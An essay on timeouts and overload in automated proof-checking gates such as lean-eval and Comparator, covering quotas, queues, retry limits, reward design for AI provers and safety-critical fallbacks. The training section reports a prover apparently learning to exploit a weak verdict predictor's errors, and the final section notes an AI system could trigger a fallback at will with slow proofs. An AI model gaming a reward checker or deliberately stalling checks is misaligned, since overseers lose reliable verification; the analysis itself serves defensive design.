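Lean's developers run a public gate that generated proofs could exhaust. lean-eval is a benchmark of theorems that are hard to formalise, and anyone can submit solutions, which Comparator checks automatically, according to Lean's introduction to the leaderboard. The top entry on the leaderboard, Axiom Math's prover, had solved 264 problems. Checking those solutions would take about an hour and a half at 20 seconds each, or 44 hours at ten minutes each. Failed attempts would add to that time.

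In 2026 leanprover, the Lean developers' organisation on GitHub, wrote a security document for lean-eval. It covers the dangers that a submission might escape from the sandbox and that Comparator might accept a solution that doesn't prove the required theorem. In it, leanprover asks people to report privately any credit for an unproved theorem, access to another team's private source, or code that runs outside the sandbox. The document doesn't mention submissions that slow the service down, and it sets no limit on processor time or memory.

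The sandbox controls which files a submission can write and which programs it can start, but not how long they run, so it doesn't fill this gap. The part of lean-eval that receives submissions has its own threat model, which may include time limits. lean-eval also runs on GitHub's hosted machines, where GitHub normally stops any job after six hours. That prevents an endless check, but the limit is very generous. If 5% of submissions ran for six hours and the rest for 10 seconds, the average would be 18 minutes and capacity would fall below 1%. GitHub runs several jobs at once, so a single slow submission wouldn't hold up all the others, but it caps how many can run together.

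Comparator has no time or memory setting (see the section on Lean's limits). Lean's list of the assumptions behind Comparator covers the trusted files, the sandbox and the correctness of the kernel. Comparator's guarantee applies only if the command succeeds, and doesn't include that the command will finish. Comparator was built for a series of AI mathematics competitions on Kaggle, which imposes its own limits on running time. Leaving limits to the host is reasonable if the host sets them, but someone who installs Comparator on a private server gets none by default.

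Stronger protection against false theorems can also add to a gate's load. In May 2026, lean-eval checked solutions only with Lean's own kernel. According to Lean's later instructions for participants, solutions are also checked with nanoda. On `navier-stokes-euler`, nanoda would add about 8 minutes to the 11 minutes the official kernel takes.

### Two earlier verifiers with the same problem

Java programs usually reach a computer as bytecode, instructions that a verifier checks for safety before they run. In 2003 Andreas Gal, Christian Probst and Michael Franz showed that a valid program could take the verifier an excessively long time to check. The verifier had to work out the type of each variable at each point in the program, and it sometimes went over the same code many times before the results stopped changing. Gal, Probst and Franz attributed the problem to the algorithm, so fixing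 one company's implementation would not have been enough.

Java has since moved to a different method, which its developers first designed for small devices. The compiler writes the types into the program, and the verifier only confirms them in one pass. Programs compiled for Java 7 or later must include this information. This approach follows the predictability view and works well for Java because the extra information makes a program only slightly longer, whereas writing out every step of a computation can make a Lean proof thousands of times longer.

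Linux can load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel, for example to monitor network traffic. A faulty one could crash the computer, so a verifier first simulates the paths the program might take. Each branch can double the number of paths, so Linux stops the verifier after a million simulated instructions and rejects the program with a message that it is too large.

This is a rejection rule, but a fairly good one. Like a gas limit, it counts steps instead of seconds, so the computer's speed doesn't affect the result. The author can also tell from the message that the program was rejected for being too complex for the verifier, not for being unsafe. However, developers sometimes have to rewrite or split safe programs to get them through. Linux distributions commonly let only privileged users load eBPF programs, which keeps most potential attackers away from the verifier, but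 a public gate for proofs can't restrict its users this way.

### Whether overload can lead to a wrong acceptance

Running out of time or memory doesn't make a sound kernel accept a false theorem. In Comparator the replay comes last, so a run that stops early never reports success. The risk comes from the scripts and people around the checker.

Mian and Siddique describe a small example in their project log. The check that compared their shared table with its definition ran out of heartbeats, but a script that filtered Lean's output hid the error and so reported success. They found the mistake and fixed it. Their final theorem depends on that check, so Lean couldn't have built it while the check was missing. But a gate that relied on such a script would have opened after a timeout.

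Operators might also respond to overload by weakening the check, for example by skipping the replay or dropping the second kernel when the queue is long. An attacker who knows this can fill the queue to trigger the weaker check, much like the attack on a second checker described earlier. An overloaded gate is safer if it accepts no proof without the full check and lets the queue grow.

False rejections are much more likely than wrong acceptances. If 60 checks share a processor, a proof that normally takes 10 seconds takes about ten minutes and may hit a limit on elapsed time. Limiting each submission's processor time instead avoids this. Each submission also needs its own memory limit, or one large submission can cause the operating system to kill the process checking somebody else's valid proof.

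lean-eval's developers already test for a comparable failure in their sandbox. On a computer that lacks the necessary feature, the sandbox program silently runs code without protection. leanprover's security document therefore requires a test before every submission, in which a harmless file tries to write to five places and must succeed in only one. An operator could test time limits in the same way, by regularly submitting a file that is certain to run too long and confirming that the gate stops it, records the timeout and stays shut.

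### Defences against overload

A quota works better if it limits processor time instead of the number of submissions. A team allowed an hour of checking a day can submit 360 ordinary proofs but only six that run to a 600-second limit. An attacker needs 24 accounts to keep one processor busy all day, so the quota helps only if accounts are hard to create. The quota also excludes Mian and Siddique's proof, which needs 30 times the daily allowance. An operator can make exceptions for such proofs, since they are rare and a team can explain in advance why it needs the time.

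Authors usually know how long their proof takes to check because they have compiled it. A gate could ask for an estimate with each submission and stop the check if it runs far over. Honest authors would lose little, and the operator could schedule a 30-hour check for a quiet period. Authors could still give false estimates, but a high one would only use up their own quota faster.

Separate queues keep ordinary submissions from waiting behind slow ones. The gate in the earlier example receives 60 submissions an hour, of which 5% run to the 600-second limit. Suppose the operator now stops every check after 60 seconds and passes the unfinished ones to a second processor, which restarts them with the full 600 seconds. By the same formula, the average wait for the first processor falls from 441 seconds to about 3. The second processor is busy half the time, and a slow proof waits about five minutes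 for it on average. Restarting repeats the first 60 seconds of work, which adds 10% to the processor time for each slow check.

Part of that improvement comes from having a second processor, but two processors sharing one queue would still let slow checks hold up fast ones. An attacker can also fill the slow queue and delay every legitimate proof that needs it, so the slow queue needs quotas as well.

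A fast checker can help sort proofs even if the operator doesn't trust its verdicts. With a 10-second cutoff, for example, a gate would have sent `navier-stokes-euler` to the slow queue, because nano-lean took 16 seconds to check it. The same cutoff would put `proj-applied-struct` in the wrong queue, because that file is fast in nano-lean but slow in the official kernel. Such an error would affect only the queue, since the gate would still use the official kernel's verdict.

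Charging for checks makes attackers pay in proportion to the load they create. On a blockchain that charges for gas, whoever starts an evmlean check pays for the work even if the gas runs out. A gate could also charge without a blockchain. Suppose an hour on one processor costs 5 cents. A 600-second check would then cost less than a cent, and Mian and Siddique's 30 hours would cost $1.50. An attacker who wanted to occupy 100 processors for a day would pay $120. That is not much of a deterrent, but the operator could spend the money on another 100 processors for the same day. Florath's proof would cost more per hour because it needs a machine with a very large memory.

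Even small fees can put off students and volunteers, and they require a payment system. A refundable deposit is less off-putting. The submitter pays in advance for checking up to the time limit and gets the money back if the gate accepts the proof. Someone who sends files that always time out loses every deposit. The author of a valid proof that times out also loses the deposit, so the operator should return it if a later check with more time or a better checker succeeds.

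## What a timeout says about a proof, and which rule follows

A proof that times out may still be valid, and its theorem may still be true. Floris van Doorn posted an extreme example in Lean's community chat (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024). The theorem was `True`, which has a one-word proof. Van Doorn's proof unnecessarily went through a function that reaches 1,000 by repeatedly adding 1, and it ran out of a deliberately small heartbeat budget. Lean reported the timeout and didn't record the theorem, so a later command couldn't find it.

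Leaving the theorem out was safe, because setting a time limit too low can't let in a false theorem. A checker can accept more proofs under a longer limit and fewer under a shorter one, but if its kernel is sound, every proof it accepts is valid. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), Carneiro applied the same idea to a checker whose computations might never end. If the checker is limited to a large fixed number of steps, it becomes possible to prove in Lean that it always stops and is sound.

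The drawback is that some valid proofs lie outside A(t), and the gate falsely rejects them. The number of false rejections depends on which proofs time out.

### A timeout as evidence

A timeout can still be evidence for or against a proof's validity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gate receives 1,000 submissions, 300 of them valid, and that 2% of the valid ones and 10% of the invalid ones time out. That makes 6 valid and 70 invalid timeouts, so the probability that a timed-out proof is valid is 6/76, or about 8%, compared with 30% before the check.

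Now suppose valid proofs need a lot of computation, while most invalid ones fail early. If 20% of the valid proofs and 2% of the invalid ones time out, the same calculation gives 81%.

| Assumption | Valid proofs that time out | Invalid proofs that time out | Chance that a timed-out proof is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid proofs run longer | 6 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 8% |
| No difference | 15 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 30% |
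| Valid proofs run longer | 60 of 300 | 14 of 700 | 81% |

An operator who rejects every timeout loses 2% of the valid proofs in the top row and 20% in the bottom row. If each recheck takes ten minutes, recovering each lost proof takes about two hours of processor time in the top row and about 12 minutes in the bottom row.

Either a valid or an invalid proof may take longer to check. A checker can stop at the first error in an invalid proof, but it has to go through the whole of a valid one. However, it can confirm an equality as soon as one route works, while it can deny one only after every route has failed. Some of the Lean Kernel Arena's performance tests come in valid and invalid versions, and neither version is consistently slower. The official kernel takes 19.4 seconds on the valid version of `ite-taken-branch` and 6.8 on the invalid one, but 0.5 seconds on the valid version of `loop-unfolded-once`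 and 14.2 on the invalid one. Which version is slower can also depend on the checker. The valid version of `proj-applied-struct` is the slower one for the official kernel but the faster one for nano-lean.

Measurements from real use disagree just as much. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) rechecked 870 machine-written proofs that had timed out at 60 seconds, this time with a 600-second limit. Lean reached a verdict on 797, of which 463 (58.1%) were valid. The remaining 73 timed out again, so between 53% and 62% of the original timeouts were valid proofs, depending on how many of those 73 are valid.

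The figures for Comparator suggest the opposite. Xin and colleagues ran AXLE's checker, Comparator and SafeVerify on the same 1,000 requests. AXLE's checker accepted 58 of the 938 proofs on which Comparator finished, and 58 of the 999 proofs in the comparison with SafeVerify. The second comparison leaves out only one request, so AXLE's checker accepted at most one of the 62 proofs on which Comparator timed out. Only about 6% of the requests were valid, which explains part of the difference from Milikic and colleagues' result. But the invalid proofs in this sample also timed out more often, at about 6.5% compared with less than 2% of the valid ones.

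The estimates of 58% and less than 2% are too far apart for a general figure to be useful. An operator can measure the rate on their own system by rechecking a random sample of timeouts with ten times the limit. Rechecking fifty proofs at 600 seconds each takes at most 8.3 hours of processor time and is enough to distinguish a rate near 58% from one near 2%.

### How often to try again

Rerunning a proof with the same limit helps only if something other than the proof caused the timeout, such as a busy machine. AXLE automatically retries a request after a worker crash or a network error. Milikic and colleagues gave each proof a second attempt after a timeout when they compared the speed of two Lean servers.

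If the proof itself is slow, the operator needs a larger limit but usually doesn't know how large. One solution is to double the limit after each timeout. Suppose a proof needs 700 seconds and the first limit is 60. The checker runs out of time at 60, 120, 240 and 480 seconds, and succeeds on the fifth attempt, which has a limit of 960. The failed attempts took 900 seconds, so the total is 1,600 seconds, about 2.3 times what the proof needed.

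Doubling never wastes much more than this. Let T be the time the proof needs and B the limit of the attempt that succeeds, after at least one failure:

1. The previous limit, B/2, was too short, so B is less than 2T.
2. The failed attempts had limits of B/2, B/4, B/8 and so on, which add up to less than B.
3. Even if the operator reserves a processor for the whole of the last limit, the total is less than 2B, and therefore less than 4T.

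If the processor becomes free as soon as the check succeeds, the total is less than 3T. Adding a fixed 60 seconds to the limit each time would be much worse. The 700-second proof would then take 12 attempts and 4,660 seconds, and the ratio of total time to T would keep growing for slower proofs.

The bound holds only if the proof finishes, and some reductions never end. Starting from 60 seconds, the tenth doubling gives a limit of 17 hours and the twentieth gives two years, so the operator has to decide in advance which attempt will be the last. Milikic and colleagues' figures give some idea of where returns diminish. Raising the limit from 60 to 600 seconds settled 92% of their timeouts and took at most 145 hours of processor time. Raising it to 6,000 seconds could settle at most the remaining 73 and might take another 122 hours.

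The alternative is to ask for a different proof. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2020), Donald Sebastian Leung asked about a proof that timed out after about ten seconds, although proofs that took more than 30 seconds had compiled. Leung suggested moving parts of it into separate lemmas. Carneiro replied that users could also switch off Lean's limit.

Restructuring the proof is the only one of these remedies that can help if the checker ran out of stack. It is also better when the checking time grows exponentially. In Gross's original examples, each extra machine word multiplied the time by about 11, so doubling the limit would not have covered even one more word. Restructuring is most worthwhile when many people will check the proof again, and it takes the least effort when the prover is a program that can easily produce another version. A larger limit makes more sense if the argument consists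 of a long computation, as in Mian and Siddique's proof about powerful numbers, or if the author can't find what makes the proof slow.

Splitting a proof into lemmas, as Leung proposed, may not reduce the total work, so it may not help when the limit applies to the whole submission.

### Timeouts that went unnoticed

An operator can apply these rules only after learning that a timeout happened, and Lean 3 did not always report one clearly. Van Doorn (2019) reported in *Finding (deterministic) timeout* that a change to Mathlib that year made one file time out. Building the library from the command line produced no error for that file. The first error came from another file that imported it, because Lean had not saved a compiled version of the file that had timed out. In the editor, a file that imported the faulty one showed no errors.

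Three years later, Lean 3 still raised no error if it timed out while saving a compiled file. Mathlib's build already ran Lean twice, so Ben Toner suggested raising the limit for the second run only, as mathlib's *increase olean generation timeout* (2022) describes. The first run still reported every proof that exceeded the old limit, and the second had more time to save the files.

Mathlib's *Make build step fail if lean returns nonzero value* corrected another fault in the build. The build script passed Lean's output to another program, and this hid Lean's exit code. If Lean ran out of memory on the second run, the step still appeared to succeed, so a gate that checked only that step would have accepted the build. The problem surfaced only later, for example when another tool checked the code's style.

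Software can also report an interrupted check as a flaw in the proof, as the Lean Kernel Arena's connection to nanoda does. This can make a checker look better as well as worse. If nanoda crashed on an invalid proof, the Arena would count the crash as a correct rejection. If a program connected this way crashed on every file, it would get a perfect score on the 97 invalid proofs.

An automated build in Isabelle, another proof assistant, stopped in July 2025 with a message that a proof method had failed. The developers suspected a timeout. Paulson (2025) wrote in *SMT reconstruction failures* that running the same material locally did not reproduce the failure. An author who trusted the message would have looked for a mistake in the proof.

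In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom treated exhausted budgets differently from infrastructure failures. In the main benchmark run, they counted an attempt that used up its $300 budget as unsolved, because the budget was part of the test. They later made further attempts with one model, and infrastructure failures ended some of these before a verdict. They left those attempts out of their counts.

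### Benchmarks and libraries

No single rule suits every gate, because a false rejection costs more in some uses than in others, and so does waiting.

| Use | How to record a timeout | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Unsolved, but listed separately from invalid proofs | Keep the proof and recheck it outside the score |
| Mathematical library | Not accepted yet | Retry once, then ask the author for a faster proof |
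| Training an AI prover | No label | Leave it out of the reward and recheck a sample |
| Time-critical actions | Refused | Take a fallback action that was checked in advance |

A public benchmark needs the same published limit for everyone, so a proof that exceeds it should earn no points. Leaving timeouts out of the total would reward a prover for making its doubtful proofs slow. But if a proof is valid and only takes too long to check, an operator can still report the problem as solved, separately from the score. Adamczewski and Bloom did this with a result that exceeded their $300 limit for finding a proof. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra when they ran the benchmark, so they metered its spending at another model's lower prices. When they later recalculated the costs, they found that one success, a disproof of the first problem on the Erdős list, had cost $405, and they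 left it out of the score.

The rule's effect on scores depends on the benchmark. Milikic and colleagues collected 81,660 proofs for their benchmark and left out the 418 (0.5%) that timed out. Counting those as failures would hardly have changed the overall results. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the best model solved 2 of 68 conjectures, and a timeout on either proof would have halved its score.

The rejection view suits a library best. One new proof that took ten minutes to check would add 30% to the time the official kernel takes to check all of Mathlib. The author is usually available to improve the proof, and waiting does little harm. The maintainers should still retry once before asking for a rewrite, since failures like Paulson's may have nothing to do with the proof.

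Old proofs need more lenient treatment because a Lean update can break a proof that used to check quickly, as Mitra found. By then, other theorems may depend on the proof and its author may have moved on. Maintainers could temporarily raise the limit for such a proof while someone repairs it, instead of removing everything that depends on it.

### Training an AI prover

In training, a timeout often earns a reward of zero, the same as an invalid proof. Milikic and colleagues trained a prover with a method that compares several attempts at the same problem. The model writes eight proofs, each with a reward r of 1 or 0, and the training strengthens or weakens each one according to this score:

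(r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose four of the eight proofs are valid, so each valid proof scores +1 and each invalid one −1. If one valid proof times out and gets a reward of zero, its score falls to −0.77, and training pushes the model away from a correct argument. If only one of the eight is valid and it times out, all the rewards are equal, and such groups have no effect on the model, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training rewards. Timeouts are therefore most harmful on hard problems, where valid proofs are scarce.

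At a 60-second limit, these errors were rare. Of the proofs in that sample, 870 (3.6%) timed out, and 463 (about 1.9%) timed out but turned out to be valid. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), noisy rewards mostly slow training down, as long as valid answers are rewarded more often than invalid ones. Rewarding invalid answers is often more harmful than failing to reward valid ones.

However, a tighter limit did visible harm. Milikic and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding the same model and tested the resulting models on 488 competition-style problems. Two of the methods used Lean alone, with limits of 60 and 13 seconds. In the third, Lean checked as many proofs as it could in about 90 seconds, and other AI models predicted the verdicts on the rest.

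| Reward | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within 32 attempts | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 53.8% | 72.8% | – |
| Lean, 60 s limit | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 s |
| Lean, 13 s limit | 59.8% | 69.7% | 720 s |
| Lean plus predictions | 62.2% | 72.4% | 720 s |

The 13-second limit saved a third of the time but produced the weakest of the three trained models. Kim and Yun had suggested that discarding slow proofs teaches a model to write better proofs. Milikic and colleagues' result counts against this as a general rule. However, the two groups used different models and hardware, and a difference of two or three points between single training runs could partly be chance.

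Predicted verdicts are useful in training, but a gate should not rely on them. By the end of the training run, the predictor accepted 28.9% of invalid proofs, up from 17.8% near the start. A simpler predictor ended up accepting 99.6%, probably because the prover had learned to exploit its mistakes. Training can tolerate some wrong rewards if Lean checks the final proofs, but a gate with the same error rate would let false theorems through.

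Excluding timed-out proofs from the reward avoids teaching the model that they are wrong, but it also removes any pressure to write proofs that check quickly, so the share of timeouts could grow during training. *Checking the Checkers* reports on a similar problem, answers cut off by a length limit, and found that excluding them from training helped when the limit was short but not when it was long. A developer should therefore track how many proofs time out and how many of those are valid. If nearly all of them are invalid, as in the AXLE sample, giving timeouts a reward of zero does little harm.

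### When refusing is also dangerous

Suppose a controller in a chemical plant is about to change the flow into a reactor, and a gate must first check a proof that the change is safe. The pressure is rising, and the controller has two seconds to act, which leaves no time for a retry or a better proof if the check times out. After a timeout, the gate can't approve the change, but leaving the valve where it is may be just as dangerous.

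The designers therefore need a fallback, such as closing the valve, and they have to prove in advance that it is safe in every state where a check might time out. Engineers already build control systems this way. In 2001 Lui Sha described Simplex, a design in which a simple, reliable controller takes over when a more capable but less trusted one brings the system near the edge of its safe range.

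The fallback also shortens the time available for checking. If closing the valve takes half a second, the gate has to stop the checker after 1.5 seconds at most. Predictable checking is especially useful here because, with an explicit proof format, the gate can use the file's size to detect that a proof is too long and start the fallback immediately.

A timeout rate that hardly matters for theorems can be unacceptable for a plant. If the gate checks one action per second and 0.1% of checks time out, the valve closes about 86 times a day. An AI system that proposes the actions could also trigger the fallback at will by attaching a slow proof, so the designers have to consider what it could gain from this.

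Some systems have no action that is safe in every state. An aircraft, for example, can't stop in mid-air. Designers of such systems have to keep them out of states where safety depends on a check finishing in time.
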